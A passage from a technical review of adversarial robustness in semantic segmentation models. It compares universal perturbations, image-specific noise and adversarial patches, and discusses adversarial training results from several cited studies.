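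A defence used in a car must also be fast. In *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) argue that existing defences need too much computation because they analyse every frame separately, and consider defences that work on sequences of frames instead. A patch beside the road usually stays in view for many frames, so a defence could reuse what it found in one frame to search the next.

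## Does robustness to one kind of attack protect against the others?

Rossolini, Yatsura, and Yuan and colleagues designed defences against patches, while most other work on robust segmentation deals with small changes to every pixel. A deployed model may face both. In a few cases, we can tell from the definitions whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another. The other cases need experiments, and few researchers have run them.

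### What follows from the definitions

A universal pattern within a budget $\varepsilon$ is also a permitted image-specific attack, because an image-specific attacker is free to choose the same change every time. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, express this as an inequality between two average losses:

$$\max_{\xi\in S}\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\mathcal L(f(x+\xi),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\xi\in S}\mathcal L(f(x+\xi),y)\Big].$$

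A universal attack uses one pattern $\xi$ from the permitted set $S$ for all images, while an image-specific attack can pick the most harmful pattern in $S$ for each image. If the loss is the share of mislabelled pixels, a model's accuracy under the worst universal pattern therefore can't be lower than its accuracy under the worst image-specific noise of the same size. The same holds for pooled mIoU.

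Robustness to universal patterns doesn't guarantee robustness to image-specific attacks. Suppose brightening one colour value ruins the labels of one image, and darkening the same value ruins the labels of another. An image-specific attacker can ruin both images, but a universal pattern can ruin only one.

For a perfect attacker, bounded and minimum-norm attacks measure the same property only if both use the same definition of success. Suppose two models each keep 50% pixel accuracy under attack at 8/255. Model A labels half of the images perfectly and the other half entirely wrong, while model B mislabels half of the pixels in every image. Under ALMA prox's 99% criterion, the minimal norm is at most 8/255 for half of model A's images and for none of model B's.

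An ordinary patch breaks the l-infinity limit, and noise across the whole image changes pixels that a patch attacker may not touch, so neither kind of robustness implies the other:

| A model that truly resists | must also resist | but may fail against |
|---|---|---|
| Any noise up to $\varepsilon$, fitted to each image | Universal patterns up to $\varepsilon$, and patches that change no value by more than $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary patches, larger noise, generated scenes |
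| Any universal pattern up to $\varepsilon$ | Weaker universal patterns | Noise fitted to each image |
| Any patch up to a given size, fitted to each image | Smaller patches, and one patch used on all images | Noise across the whole image |

### When measurements break the rule

These rules apply to the strongest possible attacks, and the attacks used in a test may be weaker. Suppose the strongest image-specific noise would reduce accuracy to 1% and the strongest universal pattern would reduce it to 2%. If the tested attacks reduce accuracy only to 5% and 3%, respectively, the universal pattern will wrongly appear stronger.

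This happened in Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*. A mixture of experts combines several models, and a small network called the gate sets how much weight each one gets for a given image. The paper used two experts, one trained on urban scenes and the other on highways. The gate gave each expert either a single weight or a separate weight for each class, and some mixtures had an extra convolutional layer at the end.

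Pavlitska and colleagues compared these mixtures with single models and with simple ensembles, 18 models in all, none of them adversarially trained. They limited every attack to 0.05 of the full range, or just under 13 levels. The table gives the mIoU (%) for six of the nine DeepLabv3+ models:

| Model | No attack | FGSM, each image | PGD, each image | PGD, one pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
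| Single model | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Average of two experts | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mixture, weight per expert | 42.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| The same with extra layer | 43.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Mixture, weight per class | 44.4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| The same with extra layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

In three rows, the universal pattern does more damage than PGD noise fitted to each image. Two of the differences are tiny, but the universal pattern leaves the last model with 1.1%, while PGD leaves it with 2.8%. The worst image-specific noise must leave this model with 1.1% or less, so the PGD run, which had only ten iterations, overstated its robustness. Single-step FGSM does less damage than the universal pattern on 15 of the 18 models.

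The error affects the study's main result. Pavlitska and colleagues name the last model as the most robust DeepLabv3+ model, but it is the weakest of all nine under the universal attack. On the lower of its two PGD scores, it is about level with the single models. They also conclude that mixtures are in most cases more robust to both kinds of attack. But under the universal attack, all eight mixtures kept less mIoU than the single model that had the same architecture and was trained on the same combined data.

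A universal attack is therefore a useful check on an image-specific evaluation. If the universal attack degrades the segmentation more at the same perturbation budget, the image-specific attack was too weak.

### Adversarial training on small changes

The best evidence on robustness to small changes comes from models that Croce and colleagues trained with PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training). This method takes the backbone from a robust image classifier instead of the usual non-robust one, adds a randomly initialised head and then trains the whole model adversarially.

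Their headline comparison is 71.7% pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC at 8/255, against 0.0% for DDC-AT. But the two models have different architectures. The table separates some of the differences, with all models scored by SEA:

| Model | Starting backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | Ordinary | 3 | 50 | 0.0 |
| PSPNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 5 | 50 | 50.6 |
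| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 0.0 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 2 | 50 | 50.2 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 44.1 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 65.3 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 5 | 50 | 71.7 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 71.5 |

On DDC-AT's architecture, a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, PIR-AT reaches 50.6%. The robust backbone is only one reason for this gain. PIR-AT also uses more attack steps and trains this model only on attacked images, whereas DDC-AT uses an equal mix of attacked and clean images.

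Starting from a robust backbone matters most when training is short. With two attack steps and 50 epochs, it raises the score from 0% to 50%. With five steps and 300 epochs, a model that starts from an ordinary backbone does as well as PIR-AT after 50 epochs. PIR-AT's main advantage is therefore that it needs up to six times less training.

Croce and colleagues trained these models on noise of only 4/255, so the 8/255 test is already stronger than the training attack. The UPerNet PIR-AT model keeps 88.6% accuracy at 4/255 but only 28.1% at 12/255. Robustness extends past the noise level used in training but soon drops, even though the kind of attack stays the same.

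Accuracy under universal patterns of 8/255 could be lower than the 71.7% measured with SEA. It cannot fall below the true worst-case accuracy for image-specific noise of the same size, but SEA gives only an upper limit on that worst case. Croce and colleagues tested only l-infinity attacks on these models, none of them universal.

Newer work has the same narrow focus. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, from January 2026, compares five attacks for generating training images, but tests the trained models only on noise of up to 8/255. Its best DeepLabV3 model on Pascal VOC kept 39.9% mIoU after ten iterations of PGD and 26.6% after 20. Doubling the iterations cut the score by a third, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

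### From image-specific noise to universal patterns

Mummadi and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also protects against universal patterns. They compared the standard method, which fits noise to each training image, with their own method, shared adversarial training. Their method splits each training batch into groups of $s$ images and optimises one noise pattern per group. It takes about as much computation as the standard method.

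Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the worst average loss when $s$ images share a pattern. Two groups that share a pattern could also each have their own, so sharing can only weaken the attacker:

$$\rho^{(1)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(2)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(4)}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \rho_{\text{universal}}.$$

Standard adversarial training minimises $\rho^{(1)}$, a loose upper bound on the loss from a universal pattern. Sharing one perturbation across a larger group of images gives a tighter bound. Training against a universal pattern would minimise the loss itself, but computing a new pattern at every training step would take too long.

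When one pattern has to fool many images, a change that helps fool one image can make another harder to fool, as happens with pixels in a segmentation attack. A few images that are already confidently misclassified can also dominate the cross-entropy loss, so Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss for each image once the probability of its true class falls to 0.2.

On Cityscapes, they fine-tuned an FCN-8 model with both methods. They chose settings that brought both models to about 45% mIoU on clean images, compared with 49.3% before. The standard method used noise of 8 levels, and the shared method used 30 levels and groups of five. They then searched for the smallest noise that produced a chosen label map on 95% of the pixels, and for the smallest universal pattern that caused errors of any kind. The table gives the sizes in levels out of 255:

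| Training | Chosen map, noise fitted to each image | Chosen map, universal pattern | Any errors, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Standard adversarial training roughly triples the size that a universal pattern needs. This gain is an empirical finding that the inclusion rule doesn't explain. If 11 levels is the true minimum for image-specific noise, the rule only guarantees that universal patterns below 11 levels fail to produce the chosen map, and the universal patterns found on the ordinary model already needed almost 20.

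The shared method does better against universal patterns and worse against image-specific noise. Mummadi and colleagues explain this by how the attacks differ. Image-specific noise can add structure from the target map and also weaken existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal pattern can't erase edges whose position the attacker doesn't know, so it has to add stronger structure of its own. Training on shared noise mostly teaches the model to ignore added structure. In their example images, both kinds of noise fit this explanation, but no experiment isolates the two effects.

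The result comes from one old network, and the final test used only 16 images. All the sizes are upper limits. At 111.7 levels the pattern dominates the photograph, so a person might also have trouble recognising the original street.

Mummadi and colleagues found the same thing in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the smallest universal pattern that caused a 75% error rate measured 14.9 levels for an ordinary model. Shared training could raise this to 44.1 levels, with clean accuracy falling from 93% to about 90%. Standard adversarial training came within about 5 levels of shared training at equal clean accuracy.

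### Eight backbones under seven attacks

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran bounded, minimum-norm and unconstrained attacks on one set of segmentation models. They compared a ResNet-50 backbone trained on labelled images with seven self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by learning similar features for two views of the same picture. None of the backbones had adversarial training. They put each backbone in a DeepLabV3+ model, usually with its weights frozen.

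As image classifiers, most of the self-supervised models were more robust than the supervised one. MoCo v3, the most robust, lost 46% of its accuracy on average under attack, compared with 55% for the supervised model. This advantage almost disappeared in segmentation. On Pascal VOC with frozen backbones, all eight models lost between 73% and 78% of their mIoU.

Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts specific to segmentation may override the backbone's robustness. The attacks may also have been strong enough to hide any difference. DAG, for example, left every model below 0.1% mIoU. PIR-AT shows that a robust backbone can help a segmentation model, but both the backbone and the finished model had adversarial training.

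The detailed results in their *Supplementary Material* show that the models' ranking depends heavily on the attack. On Cityscapes, MoCo v3 has the highest mIoU of the eight models under PGD (12.2%) and the lowest under ALMA prox (3.0%). SimCLR, another self-supervised model, is first under ALMA prox (8.4%) and sixth under PGD (9.9%). The rank correlation between the two attacks is −0.17, where 1 means they put the models in the same order, −1 means the orders are reversed, and about 0 means the orders are unrelated.

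The low correlations between different kinds of attack are weak evidence that robustness to one kind is unrelated to robustness to another, because two attacks of the same kind are hardly better correlated. ALMA prox and FMN, both minimum-norm attacks, have a correlation of only about 0.3. With eight models, correlations this small could easily arise by chance.

The scores are also a poor measure of minimum-norm attacks, because the tables report the mIoU and the share of mislabelled pixels but not the size of the change. On Cityscapes, ALMA prox mislabelled between 78% and 94% of the pixels, short of its 99% target, so these scores mainly reflect how often its search failed. A model on which it reached 99% with a change of 20 levels would appear weaker than one on which it fell short of 99%.

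Averaging over attacks can also be misleading. BYOL has the lowest average on Cityscapes, 10.1% mIoU, compared with 15.6% for VICReg. The gap comes entirely from ASMA, which barely affected several of the models and left VICReg at 65.4% and BYOL at 18.6%. Over the other six attacks, BYOL averages 8.6% and VICReg 7.3%. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so a model's lowest score matters more than its average.

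### How far is a patch from small noise?

A full-size Cityscapes image has $D=1024\times2048\times3$, or about 6.3 million, colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise that changes each of them by $\varepsilon$ has a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt D$. A patch that covers a share $s$ of the image can reach $\sqrt{sD}$ if every value under it moves from one end of the scale to the other. For $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $s=2.3\%$:

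| Measure | Noise on every value | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one value (l-infinity) | 0.031 | 1 |
| Euclidean length (l2) | 79 | 380 |
| Sum of all changes (l1) | 197,000 | 145,000 |
| Number of values changed | 6.3 million | 145,000 |

The patch is almost five times as large as the noise in Euclidean length. Over a mid-grey area, each value can change by only half the scale, but the patch is still more than twice as large. With full-scale changes, the two lengths are equal when the patch covers a fraction $s=\varepsilon^2$ of the image, which is about 0.1%, or a square 45 pixels wide.

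A model that resisted every change with a length of up to 380 would be safe from this patch. But it would also have to resist noise of almost 39 levels on every value, because that noise has about the same length. On the robust model of Croce and colleagues, a bounded attack at 32 levels mislabelled at least 99% of the pixels in every test image, so protecting a model from patches in this way is far from feasible.

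The sum of changes gives a more hopeful comparison. Suppose a pixel's logit responds linearly to the image, with sensitivity $g_i$ to colour value $i$. Noise can then move the logit by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, and a patch by at most the sum of $|g_i|$ over the values it covers. If the sensitivity is spread evenly, the patch is slightly weaker, moving the logit by at most 2.3% of the total sensitivity, compared with 3.1% for the noise. If a tenth of the sensitivity lies under the patch, the patch can move the logit about three times as far as the noise.

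Adversarial training lowers a model's sensitivity to small changes, which should make patches less effective too. But it controls the model's behaviour only when pixel values stay within a few levels of the original photograph, and a patch can change them by up to 255 levels. It also doesn't stop attention from giving a small region most of the weight. So L-infinity training could plausibly help against patches, but neither the norms nor the linear argument shows that it does.

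### The missing tests

None of the experiments described so far tests an l-infinity-trained segmentation model against patches or generated scenes. A brief search for such a test with patches found none, which is weak evidence that none exists. Anyone running this test would have to optimise new patches on the robust model, because *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* shows that a patch hardly affects models other than the one it was optimised on.

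Image classifiers offer a loose analogy. Çağatan and colleagues tested eight ImageNet models against PGD with a very small budget and against Pixle, which changes a small number of pixels without limiting how much each one changes. The models that kept the most accuracy under PGD were mostly the same ones that kept the most under Pixle (rank correlation 0.86). Two of the models, Barlow Twins and VICReg, have nearly identical scores on every image-specific attack, but leaving one out doesn't weaken the correlation. However, Pixle searches at random without using the gradient, the pixels it changes don't form a single printed region, and none of the models had adversarial training. The result is a reason to run the same comparison on segmentation models, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome.

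Evidence on architectures is less encouraging. According to Mummadi and colleagues, Arnab and colleagues found that residual connections and processing at several scales make segmentation models more robust to adversarial noise. PSPNet has both, yet Nesti's patches damaged it more than they damaged any of the three real-time models, and Nakka and Salzmann found it easier to attack from a distance than a plain FCN. The studies used different models and attacks, so they only suggest that a design that helps against noise can make a model more vulnerable to patches.

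Shared adversarial training may protect against patches better than standard adversarial training does. A patch can't weaken edges elsewhere in the scene, so it has to influence distant pixels through the structure it adds, and shared training seems to protect against that kind of change. But unlike a patch, the shared noise used in training covers the whole image at limited strength, and nobody appears to have tested models trained on it against patches.

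A proof of robustness to patches gives no protection from noise. Demasked Smoothing needs at least three of its five versions of an image to be free of the patch, but noise across the whole image alters all five. Limiting attention has no clear effect on noise either, because noise can act on every position at once without drawing extra attention weight to any of them.

Generated scenes are even harder to relate to the other attacks. Adversarial training teaches a model to give images close to a training photograph the same labels as that photograph. A generated street with unusual textures may be far from every training photograph, so neither the attack definitions nor the training method gives a reason to expect protection.
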